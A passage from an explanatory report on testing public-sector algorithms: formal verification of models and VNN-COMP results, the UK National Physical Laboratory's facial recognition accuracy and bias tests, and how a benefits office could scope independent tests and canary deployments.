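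The loss of accuracy might be smaller on benefits data, but the office would have to measure it. A large loss is also worth investigating, because it can mean either that the rule is wrong or that the model has learned nonsense.

Kumar also compared proof with SHAP, a popular method that explains a prediction by estimating how much each input contributed to it. The model broke the groundwater rule at one site by giving a 91% probability of sliding where the groundwater was 5.65 m deep. SHAP ranked groundwater as the least important of the four inputs. An engineer who read the explanation would have seen a nearby river bank, strong shaking and a steep slope, and would probably have found the prediction reasonable.

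Zhao and colleagues studied models closer to public decisions. They trained ensembles of 50 trees, each at most three questions deep, on five datasets that fairness researchers often use. For a model that predicted income from US census records, they proved that changing only race or only gender never changed the prediction. Changing only gender altered the prediction for 1.5% of possible inputs in a model built on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and for 2.2% in a German credit model. In a Portuguese bank's marketing model, changing only the client's age altered the prediction for 8.2% of possible inputs.

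These are percentages of all conceivable inputs, many of which describe people who don't exist. A fault that affects 2% of conceivable applicants might affect none of the actual applicants, or a tenth of them. To find out, an office would have to count how many of its own applications fall in the affected boxes.

In a stricter check, Zhao and colleagues also let the two people's numerical answers differ by up to 10% of each answer's range. Their verifier finished all 25 checks, basic and stricter, within the ten-minute limit, though one took 557 seconds. Larger ensembles would be harder to check because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Devos and colleagues designed their verifier to give upper and lower bounds even if the user stops it early.

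### What the annual competition shows

Neural networks are harder to verify than the kind of trees Zhao and colleagues used. The best evidence of what is possible comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which teams submit verifiers and the organisers run them on machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier solves it by proving that the network has the property or finding a counterexample within that time.

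*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, solved 2,575 of the regular problems.

The July 2026 competition was bigger, with 13 tools and 24 regular sets containing 3,373 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the four tools that solved the most problems and two others:

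| Tool | Regular problems solved | Share | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | None listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 8% | 955 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool, which its developer entered to show how much a non-expert could achieve, so its 46% is encouraging. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A capable verifier evidently takes much less effort to write than it used to.

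The 94% figure needs careful interpretation, though. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to 138 million, but 1,080 of the 3,373 problems came from one set that used networks of about 4,000 parameters, and only 18 involved the largest network. Many of the image problems are also much narrower than any question a public office would ask. Each tests whether tiny changes to the pixels of one picture could change its label, so a proof covers only that picture and nearly identical versions of it.

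The teams also tune their tools to the competition, which ordinary users can't easily do. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image networks. For one large group of networks that read handwritten digits, 2,308 of 2,500 problems were solved by at least one of the three verifiers that run on graphics processors, but only 948 were solved by all three. For digit networks with a common component called max-pooling, 128 of 400 problems were solved by at least one of the three. Those verifiers are several years old and today's are better, but an office's results could still depend heavily on which tool it picked.

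The wrong answers are more worrying than the unsolved problems, because people will rely on a proof. Some have mundane causes. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug that spoiled the tool's counterexamples. Others come from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so an input can break a rule on one machine and satisfy it on another. SobolBox searches by sampling and can report a property as proved without a sound proof. In 2025, it had 55 wrong answers if counterexamples had to break the rule exactly, and 437 if the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The 2026 rules are stricter about which counterexamples can refute another tool's proof.

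These counts are probably too low. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so the organisers usually catch a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. A few sets contain problems with known answers, including some with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches tend to miss them. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

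Until then, an office that commissions a proof should ask for the result from two unrelated verifiers and run any counterexample through the live software. Kumar did the latter and took care to match the model's rounding. The formula also had to include a starting score that the software stores separately from the trees. Leaving it out would have shifted every score, so the proofs would not have applied to the model in use.

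### Proving the wrong property

A model that flags nobody has all three properties in the table of examples for the benefits office. It never raises anyone's risk, treats every nationality alike and never flags anyone over 80, but it also finds no errors. A test campaign is needed to determine whether a model is fit for use, because having these properties does not show that it is.

A proven property can also be harmful. Suppose the office proves that attaching a payslip never raises an applicant's risk score. This seems fair to honest applicants, whose payslips count in their favour. But if a gang starts submitting forged payslips from one invented employer, the model should treat those payslips as a warning sign, and the proof guarantees that it won't. The proof is correct, but the specification doesn't match the office's aim, which was to reward true evidence. No property of the model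 alone can express that aim, because the model's inputs don't include whether a payslip is genuine.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in effect responds to this problem by including a model of the outside world in the proof. The model need not describe the world completely, but the proposal calls for it to cover all potential future effects that matter to the safety specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. This shifts the difficulty to building the model. The office's model would have to describe how people make mistakes, how they lie and how they change their behaviour once they learn what triggers an investigation, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that accurately enough to support a guarantee. The idea is more promising for machines whose surroundings obey known physical laws.

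### Proxies for a protected attribute

A proof that a protected attribute never changes a decision is the easiest kind to overinterpret, because an office can make the claim true simply by leaving the attribute out of the model. Zhao and colleagues' proofs for the census model took less than a tenth of a second, which suggests that its trees did not use race or gender.

Suppose the benefits model doesn't use country of birth, but does ask whether the applicant has moved home in the past year. Of the 50,000 applicants, 10,000 were born abroad, and 60% of them have moved, compared with 10% of the other 40,000. The model flags 30% of those who have moved and 5% of those who haven't. It therefore flags 2,000 of the applicants born abroad, or 20%, and 3,000 of the others, or 7.5%. Changing an applicant's country of birth never changes the decision, so the proof is valid, yet people born abroad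 are about 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation.

The US health-care algorithm that understated Black patients' needs did not use race either, so it would have passed this proof despite its bias.

The office can seldom remove every proxy, since most facts about people correlate with membership in some group. It can instead compare how often the model flags people in each group and how often those flags are correct. Those rates depend on who applies as well as on the model, so the office has to measure them on real applications.

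### Large language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly beyond the reach of these methods. One obstacle is size. The vision transformers in one of the competition's image sets share the same basic design but have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models commonly have billions. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers on a technique aimed at large GPT models, so research has begun. The other obstacle is writing the property to be proved as a formula, which is easy for "the score never rises when income is confirmed" but not for "the summary of the applicant's letter is accurate".

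One way round this is to verify a small model that works alongside the large one. The competition's set of 1,080 problems applies this approach to chatbots. One part tests whether a model can recognise when a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The researchers reworded each question in many ways, drew a box around the resulting numbers, and asked verifiers to prove that the network classified every point in the box correctly. A proof covers many rewordings, but an unusual one could fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

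In a similar arrangement, the benefits office could have a language model read applicants' letters and fill in the answers for its tree ensemble. The office could prove that the ensemble never treats a confirmed income as a reason for suspicion. But if the language model misread a letter and recorded a confirmed income as unconfirmed, the applicant might be investigated even though the proof still held. To find out how often that happens, the office would have to check a sample of letters by hand.

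## The case for independent test campaigns, and how one is scoped

If the benefits office checks those letters itself, some of the people judging the system will also have chosen it, paid for it or promised savings from it. Even honest staff can give it the benefit of the doubt, for instance by setting aside a batch of badly scanned letters that it misread. The applicants have the most to lose from its errors, but they can't test it themselves. Supporters of independent campaigns argue that people subject to a public decision deserve evidence from someone with no stake in whether the system passes. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework", speaking for the commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales.

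Outsiders can also run a bad test, so they and the office first have to settle the scope, including which claim they will test, on which version, with whose data, and what result will count as a pass. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, has tested four facial recognition algorithms that police have used or considered. Its tests are good examples because NPL describes its methods in detail, and journalists and regulators have traced what happened afterwards.

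Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. In a retrospective search, police compare a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera still, with photographs of people they have held in custody. In live use, cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. In operator-initiated use, an officer photographs someone to check who they are. Police can set a threshold so that the software reports only matches that score above it.

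| Algorithm | Use tested | Status at the time | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC NeoFace | All three | In use in London and South Wales | April 2023 |
| Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5 | Retrospective | In use by all UK forces | December 2025 |
| Idemia MBSS | Retrospective and operator-initiated | Chosen for a future national service | December 2025 |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | Live | Used by Essex Police until August 2025 | March 2026 |

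### The claim, the version and the settings

A claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. The police forces behind the first test already knew from NIST's work that NEC's algorithm performed well in general, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They wanted to know how well it performed in their own operations, and whether its performance there depended on a person's race, age or sex.

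The National Physical Laboratory's (NPL's) *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million custody images, and police run around 25,000 facial searches on it a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. NPL set out to measure how often the software finds the right person, how often it suggests a wrong one, and whether either rate differs by ethnicity, gender or age.

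Officials can overstate a result once the test is over. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test reports that the algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) describes this replacement algorithm for retrospective searches as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The first statement applies only to certain settings, and a difference may be "not significant" because the test was too small to detect it. A careful scope would include the exact sentence that officials may use if the system passes.

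The scope must also name the algorithm's version and settings, because police can infer little about one algorithm from a test of another. Essex Police had said it would set its live system's threshold "at 0.6 or above" to get similar false positive rates across groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners pointed out that this figure came from NPL's test of NEC's algorithm, whereas Essex was using Corsight's. NPL itself warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, so 0.6 might be strict for one algorithm and very lenient for another.

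### The operating conditions

Police usually run retrospective searches on pictures from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media. NPL tested the software with custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera photographs, and selfies. All were in focus, and NPL cropped and resized them so that the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. That result is impressive for good photographs but is weak evidence of how well the software would identify a blurred figure on a shop's security camera. NPL notes that image quality varies in real use and that police may need to adjust the threshold.

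NPL's reference database included about 180,000 "filler" photographs of about 116,000 people from the Metropolitan Police's custody records. The filler images made the task realistic, since finding one person among 401 would have been far too easy. But the national database is about 105 times as large as NPL's, so each real search has many more chances of returning a lookalike.

Testing live recognition required moving people as well as photographs. In July and August 2022, the test subjects joined the crowds at five real police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Each subject walked past the cameras about ten times. The police saved the video, which also shows an estimated 132,000 members of the public. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers ran this video through Corsight's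 software.

The crowds were real, but some conditions favoured the software. Staff told the subjects to walk normally, without bunching together or looking down at their phones. The days were bright and sunny, and each subject's watchlist photograph was taken on the day of the walk, whereas a wanted person's may be several years old. Even so, the share of passes on which the software recognised the subject ranged from 84% at one Oxford Street deployment to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, so testing only at Piccadilly Circus would have produced a higher figure. Part of that range could reflect who attended each day.

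### The people affected

A system can harm people other than those it examines. In a retrospective face search, a wrong match may make somebody in the database a suspect, while the unknown person in the picture loses nothing.

Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. They held him for almost ten hours. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out.

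For live use, NPL considers passers-by who are not on the watchlist, people on the watchlist who pass the cameras, and people on the watchlist who are elsewhere. A false alert could record someone in the last group as having been at the scene.

NPL reports results by ethnicity, gender and age, and by ethnicity and gender together. It concentrated on Asian, Black and White people because they form the largest groups in the population and in arrest records. The 401 subjects included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people. The other 24 had mixed or other backgrounds, too few to say much about separately. A random sample of the public would have contained far fewer Asian and Black people, so the recruiters sought them out. Adults came from acting and extras agencies, and those under 18 from the police cadets. All consented to the use of their images in further tests of police facial recognition.

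### The reference standard and custody of the data

For most public decisions, establishing the right answer is the hardest part of a test. Facial recognition is easier because the testers can find out who their subjects are. At the live deployments, each subject wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned on each walk. NPL discarded all results for other passers-by because it could not tell whether an alert about a stranger was correct.

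Labels can still be wrong. In the Cognitec test, NPL re-examined 28 pictures that had given odd results, such as one where a small face in the background had caused a false match. It could mark the eyes in these pictures by hand and repeat the search, as police operators can. NPL also left comparisons between a pair of identical twins out of its false positive figures, although the software never mistook one for the other. Decisions like these can change a result, so testers should agree on the rules for them beforehand and report each case.

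A developer with the test images could train the software on them, or keep adjusting it until its score improved, and the test would lose its value. The scope should therefore settle who holds the images, who runs the software and how much detail the developer sees afterwards. It should also protect the subjects. In NPL's tests, the Metropolitan Police keeps the table that links names to subject numbers, so that subjects can exercise their data rights.

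NPL reused the 2022 images and video for Cognitec and Corsight, and the Home Office describes the Idemia dataset as similar but not identical. Reuse saves the expense of recruiting hundreds of people and tests different algorithms on the same faces. But each campaign gives suppliers another chance to learn about the data, directly or through detailed results. Reuse also repeats any peculiarity of the sample. If one of the 401 resembles many people in the custody records, that person will affect every test.

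Police create a related problem when they choose a threshold from the same results they cite as evidence for it. If they pick the lowest threshold at which the 401 subjects produced no false matches, another 401 people might well produce a few at that setting, so the absence of false matches is partly luck. Police can avoid this by choosing the threshold with one set of people and testing it on another. A sponsor could also keep some subjects out of the early campaigns and recruit new ones each time to replace those already used.

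### The measures and the acceptance criteria

NPL uses two measures, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

TPIR = searches that return the right person / searches where that person is in the database

FPIR = searches that return anybody above the threshold / searches where that person is not in the database

The TPIR and FPIR can be measured with the same subjects. NPL measured the TPIR by putting a portrait of each subject in the database and running 3,513 searches with other pictures of them. It measured the FPIR by running 3,914 searches with the subject's portrait left out of the database, so any match had to be wrong.

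A search can fail in either way, and changing the threshold trades one kind of failure for the other. NPL found these rates for the Cognitec software:

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
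| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false positives but missed about 8% of the people it should have found. It found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of White subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. At 0.80 it missed only 1%, but it returned a wrong person in 4.0% of searches for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, compared with 0.04% for White subjects. The false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a report on ethnicity alone would have hidden the much higher risk to Black women.

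The Home Office says that, at the threshold police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. On NPL's photographs, the rate exceeded 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If the Home Office took its figure from these tests, police were using a threshold in the range where false positives differed sharply between groups.

False positive rates on the full database are probably higher. In its Corsight report, NPL gives the rule that, as long as the false positive rate is small, a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times the rate. By this rule, the Cognitec software's rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to roughly 20% for a search of all 19 million images. This is only a rough guide, because the national database contains a different mix of people from NPL's balanced one. Still, it shows that a low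 rate on a small database should give police little reassurance.

NPL also estimated the demographic mix of the top wrong suggestions if the people police searched for had the same mix as those arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these suggestions but only about 1% of arrests, while White men would make up 29% of the suggestions and 69% of arrests. White men would still be the largest group among the wrong suggestions, which is why NPL points out that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

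NPL would consider the Cognitec system equitable if results did not vary between groups, if the variation was not statistically significant, or if it made no practical difference to the people affected. NPL set no maximum false positive rate and gave no overall verdict, so readers could draw their own conclusions. The Home Office concluded that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

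The Corsight test had a firmer criterion. The College of Policing suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 people who are not on a watchlist should trigger an alert in most operations. NPL judged a setting inequitable if the differences between groups were statistically significant and the worst-affected group exceeded that limit. It tested with a watchlist of 180,000 and divided the false alert rates by ten to estimate them for a watchlist of 18,000:

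| Threshold | Share of passes recognised | False alerts, everyone | False alerts, Black women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | About 1 in 375 | Not equitable |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | About 1 in 1,200 | Equitable |
| 63 | 83.1% | None observed | None observed | Equitable |

A watchlist of 1,800 would pass even at a threshold of 50, because the estimated rate for Black women would fall to about one in 3,700. "Equitable" therefore describes the software, threshold and watchlist together. A force that passed with a short watchlist could fail after adding names, even if the software stayed the same.

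The limit of one in 1,000 is open to dispute. Big Brother Watch (2023), a UK civil liberties group, objected to a rate of one in 6,000 after NPL's first test, because cameras in large cities can scan tens of thousands of people a day. About 38,000 people passed the cameras on the busiest test day in 2022, and at a false alert rate of one in 5,700, roughly seven of them would have set off a false alert.

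### The sample size

NPL explains that a group smaller than 401 would have made it harder to detect real differences. The number of people matters more than the number of searches. Someone who resembles a face on the watchlist on her first walk will probably resemble it on her tenth, so ten walks by one person provide much less information than one walk each by ten people. NPL therefore calculated a rate for each subject in the Corsight test and averaged them.

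Some of the headline results are based on small numbers. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software produced only seven false alerts, from three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. This is too little evidence to establish a difference between groups, let alone rule one out.

The 0.04% rate for White subjects in the Cognitec test probably also comes from one woman, since NPL's uncertainty for it is as large as the rate itself. Newspapers reported that the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as White women. That ratio is uncertain, because one more false match for a White woman could have halved it. The finding that the software wrongly matched Black women much more often is considerably more certain.

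### What the test leaves out

NPL tested only the software and put the effect of officers' review on bias "beyond the scope" of its work. This is sensible because, if testers measure the software and the officers together, the result also depends on how careful the officers are, which can make the algorithm look better or worse than it is.

The Home Office relies on officers' review as its main safeguard against the errors that NPL found. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces and look for other evidence before acting. The NPL test did not measure how well they do this. In Choudhury's case, Thames Valley Police told Wilding and Booth that officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. Choudhury, who has a beard, said that the suspect had no facial hair and looked about ten years younger. The force denied that the arrest was unlawful,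 but it had admitted to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate examined police use of retrospective facial recognition more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises its November 2026 findings, as reported by the Guardian. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and they needed further evidence. Some checked too little before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which NPL's image set did not represent.

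A second part of the campaign could have tested the officers directly. Testers could have given trained operators a mixture of correct and incorrect suggestions for the 401 subjects, without saying which were which, and recorded which ones the operators would pass on to investigators. The testers could then have reported how many incorrect suggestions were passed on, and for which groups.

### Publication, and what police did with the threshold

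The Cognitec software went into national use in 2021, and the Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023. By then, a bad result meant either withdrawing a tool that every force used or making it less productive.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to reconstruct what followed. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that NPL had found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the council refused to tell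 the journalists which threshold police were using by December 2025.

The forces were right to worry that a higher threshold removes correct matches as well as wrong ones, and it may remove many more when the picture is poor. To judge whether the higher threshold was worth using, police needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show this, because it counts both kinds of match together. Setting an acceptance criterion, and a rule for what to do if the software failed it, would have forced that argument to take place before the results came in.

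The public learned of the findings on 4 December 2025, more than 14 months after police chiefs did. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, had learned of them only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for urgent clarity. Preston and colleagues complained that nobody had told the affected communities either, and called for independent assessment before such systems go into use.

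A scope can prevent this delay by setting a publication date that applies whatever the result, and by allowing the tester to release the report if the sponsor does not. It can also require that regulators receive the findings as soon as they are ready. Sponsors may reasonably want time to correct factual errors or fix a security weakness, but a few weeks should usually be enough.

The Idemia test took place in better circumstances. The Home Office had chosen the algorithm in a competition that considered how bidders performed in its own tests, and NPL tested it before any force relied on it. The Home Office plans to use the results when it recommends operational settings, and then to monitor accuracy and fairness in use. In December 2025, it expected to begin operational testing early in 2026. By November 2026, it was telling forces they could start to adopt the new algorithm "from next year".

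### When to test again

A retest should follow a new version, a new threshold, a much longer watchlist, a new source of pictures, or evidence from elsewhere that conflicts with the original result.

Essex Police commissioned tests of its live facial recognition system from both NPL and the University of Cambridge, according to the force's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). The Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, whereas NPL recorded 89% at the same threshold on its 2022 video.

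False matches were very rare in the Cambridge test, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with one in four of the actors. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. The system was also significantly more likely to identify Black people correctly, which in practice means that a wanted person is more likely to be caught if he is Black. NPL had found a pattern in the same direction, with 94% of passes recognised for Black men and 86% for White men, but the difference was not significant.

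The force stopped its deployments after August 2025, and the ICO disclosed the pause in March 2026 in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Big Brother Watch (2026) complained that Essex had by then scanned 2.5 million faces. The force told journalists that it had reviewed the results with the supplier and sought to update the software, then obtained a further academic assessment and revised its procedures. It resumed deployments in April. If the supplier changed the algorithm, NPL's results for Apollo 4 cannot be assumed to hold for the new version without a new test.

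According to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the system then scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many wanted people the system missed. NPL and the Cambridge researchers could measure misses because they knew when each of their subjects passed the cameras.

Independent testing may soon become compulsory. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced that technologies used by law enforcement must undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster welcomed the plans but asked who would decide whether a technology works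 well enough, and how national standards would emerge.

### A scope for the benefits office

The benefits office can't scan a barcode to find out whether an application contains a serious error, so it would have to spend a much larger share of its budget than NPL did on establishing the right answers. Otherwise, the same steps apply. The limits below are only examples.

| Step | Entry in the office's test plan |
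|---|---|
| Claim | The model finds at least 60% of serious errors when staff investigate 5,000 applications a year |
| Version and settings | Version 3, its cut-off score, and the version of the language model that reads the letters |
| Operating conditions | Last year's applications from every branch, including handwritten forms and bad scans |
| People and subgroups | Applicants without errors, with separate results for carers, self-employed people and people born abroad |
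| Reference standard | Two experienced investigators re-examine each sampled application without seeing its score |
| Custody of data | The tester draws the sample and keeps the answers; the supplier sees only summary results |
| Measures and criteria | Recall of at least 60%, precision of at least 30%, and no group needlessly investigated at over 1.5 times the average rate |
| Sample size | Enough applications, including low-scoring ones, to detect a failure in the smallest listed group |
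| Left out | How investigators treat people after the model flags them, which a separate trial will cover |
| Publication | The full report within 60 days, whatever the result |
| Retest | After a new version, a new cut-off, a change in benefit rules or a serious drift alarm, and at least every two years |

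## The case for canary deployment and live trials

The office's test plan does not cover how investigators treat people after the model flags them, and a test on last year's applications could not have covered it. Suppose version 3 is in use and version 4 has just passed independent testing. Version 4 shows staff a short list of reasons beside each score, and staff find the reasons so persuasive that they begin to withhold payments before checking anything. The model's precision and recall match the testers' report, but more people who have done nothing wrong go without money.

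Supporters of live trials argue that some faults of this kind will survive every earlier test, so an office should let them surface where they affect few people and staff can still undo the damage. Amsterdam did this when it piloted a welfare model that it then dropped. An office that skips the trial is still running an experiment, but on all 50,000 applicants at once and with nobody left on the old version for comparison.

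### A practice from software engineering

ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018) recounts that in 1913 the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking a caged canary into a mine to detect dangerous gases. Software engineers borrowed the name for a way of releasing updates. Sato's *Canary Release* (2014) describes a company that routes a few users to the new version and adds more once it is satisfied with that version. Some companies pick the first users at random, and others start with their own employees. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the part of the service that receives the change "the canary" and the rest "the control". Engineers compare the two before deciding whether to proceed.

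*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation company Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Engineers usually notice a software incident, such as a crash or a slow page, within minutes.

A canary can use the same data as a drift monitor, but it compares two versions over the same weeks, while a drift monitor compares an accepted system with its own past. The result of the canary determines whether the new version gets more cases. If the government changes the housing rules halfway through, the new rules apply to both versions' cases. The drift monitor should raise an alert, but the office has no reason to attribute the problem to version 4 unless it performs worse than version 3.

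### From shadow run to full use

| Stage | Share decided by version 4 | What the office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | None | Whether version 4 works on live forms, and whom it would flag that version 3 does not |
| Canary | 5% | How staff and applicants respond, and whether harm rises sharply |
| Staged expansion | 20%, then 50% | Smaller increases in harm, effects on particular groups, and whether staff can handle the workload |
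| Full use | 100% | Whether performance changes later, through drift monitoring |

In a four-week shadow run, version 4 would score about 3,800 applications. Staff could then examine a sample of the cases where the two versions disagree. A shadow run is safe and inexpensive, but staff don't see the new scores during the run, so it can't show how they would react to them.

The office expands its use of version 4 in stages because some problems depend on how many applications it handles. When version 4 handles only one application in 20, investigators may give its flags extra attention. Once it handles half, its flags become routine and investigators may stop taking that extra care.

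### What to settle before the canary starts

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a release procedure for AI agents that modify themselves. Lonkar hasn't tried it on a real agent, but much of it suits a public office. The team freezes the new version, sets the canary's criteria in advance, and names a stopping condition and someone with the authority to stop the canary.

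The benefits office should assign each applicant to the trial or control group at random, and only once. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County that did this. A model ranked about 27,000 people with recent jail bookings, and a crisis team offered help to 100 of them a month. The researchers assigned people when they first appeared in the data, so nobody moved between groups from month to month. They also hid the risk tiers from the crisis team so that it would give everyone the same attention. The benefits office can't hide version 4's scores from investigators, because the trial is partly meant to test how investigators react to them.

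The comparison group is everyone whose application version 3 processes in the same weeks. The office could measure harm mainly by counting wrongful flags, meaning flags that lead staff to withhold payment from someone who has made no serious error. Version 3 flags 3,500 people a year who have made no serious error. Suppose staff withhold payment from 2,000 of them, or 4% of all applicants, while they investigate. Version 4 flags everyone above a fixed score, so it could exceed this rate if its scores are higher than expected on live applications or if staff trust it too much. The office decides to withdraw version 4 if the rate doubles to 8%.

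Any shift manager should be able to suspend the canary at once, without asking the project team, whose members may have promised a launch date. Restarting it should require a senior official's written decision. Besides restoring the earlier software, the rollback plan has to give staff a list of everyone whose case version 4 decided, so that they can reopen those cases and pay what the office owes.

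### How much a small canary can detect

The office receives about 960 applications a week, so a 5% canary covers about 190 in four weeks. The old rate of wrongful flags would produce about eight on average, and double that rate about 15. Because of chance variation, many of the same counts could occur at either rate.

Suppose the office wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a doubling if there is one, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of canary applications it needs is roughly

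n = (1.96 × s₀ + 0.84 × s₁)² / (0.08 − 0.04)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The term s₀ (0.206) measures how much the result for one application varies by chance if the rate is unchanged, and s₁ (0.275) measures the same variation if the rate has doubled. Both allow for the control group, which is 19 times as large as the canary. The formula gives about 250 applications, or a little over five weeks' worth. With 190, the office would have about a 70% chance of detecting the doubling.

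If the rate had doubled, those 250 applications would produce about ten extra wrongful flags. Switching everyone to version 4 for the same five weeks would produce about 200, and this difference is the main argument for a canary.

Smaller increases take longer to detect. To detect a rise from 4% to 6%, a 5% canary would need about 900 applications, or 19 weeks. At a 20% share, the office would need about 1,100 applications but would collect them in six weeks, so it makes sense to look for smaller effects during the staged expansion. The canary also provides very little evidence about small groups. It would include only about one of the 300 carers whom the earlier model wrongly rated as high risk, and very rare errors need far larger tests.

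### Looking at the results more than once

A responsible manager would look at the first results before five weeks had passed. But repeated looks raise the risk of a false alarm, as they do in drift monitoring. With an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches, the risk of at least one false alarm would be about 14%.

Sequential tests solve this problem. One approach, called alpha spending, divides the 5% among the planned checks. The office might assign very little to the early checks, so that only an extreme result stops the canary in the first week, and keep most of the 5% for the end. Another approach, the betting method used in drift monitoring, lets the office check the results after every application.

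The office again starts with a notional £1. A wrongful flag is twice as likely at a rate of 8% as at 4%, so each one doubles the balance. Every other application multiplies it by 0.92/0.96, or about 0.958. If the true rate is still 4%, the bet is fair, since 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1. The office rolls back if the balance reaches £20, which again limits the chance of a false alarm to one in 20. For managers who would rather count cases than pounds, the rule works out as follows:

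| End of week | Applications so far | Wrongful flags expected at 4% | Wrongful flags expected at 8% | Roll back at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
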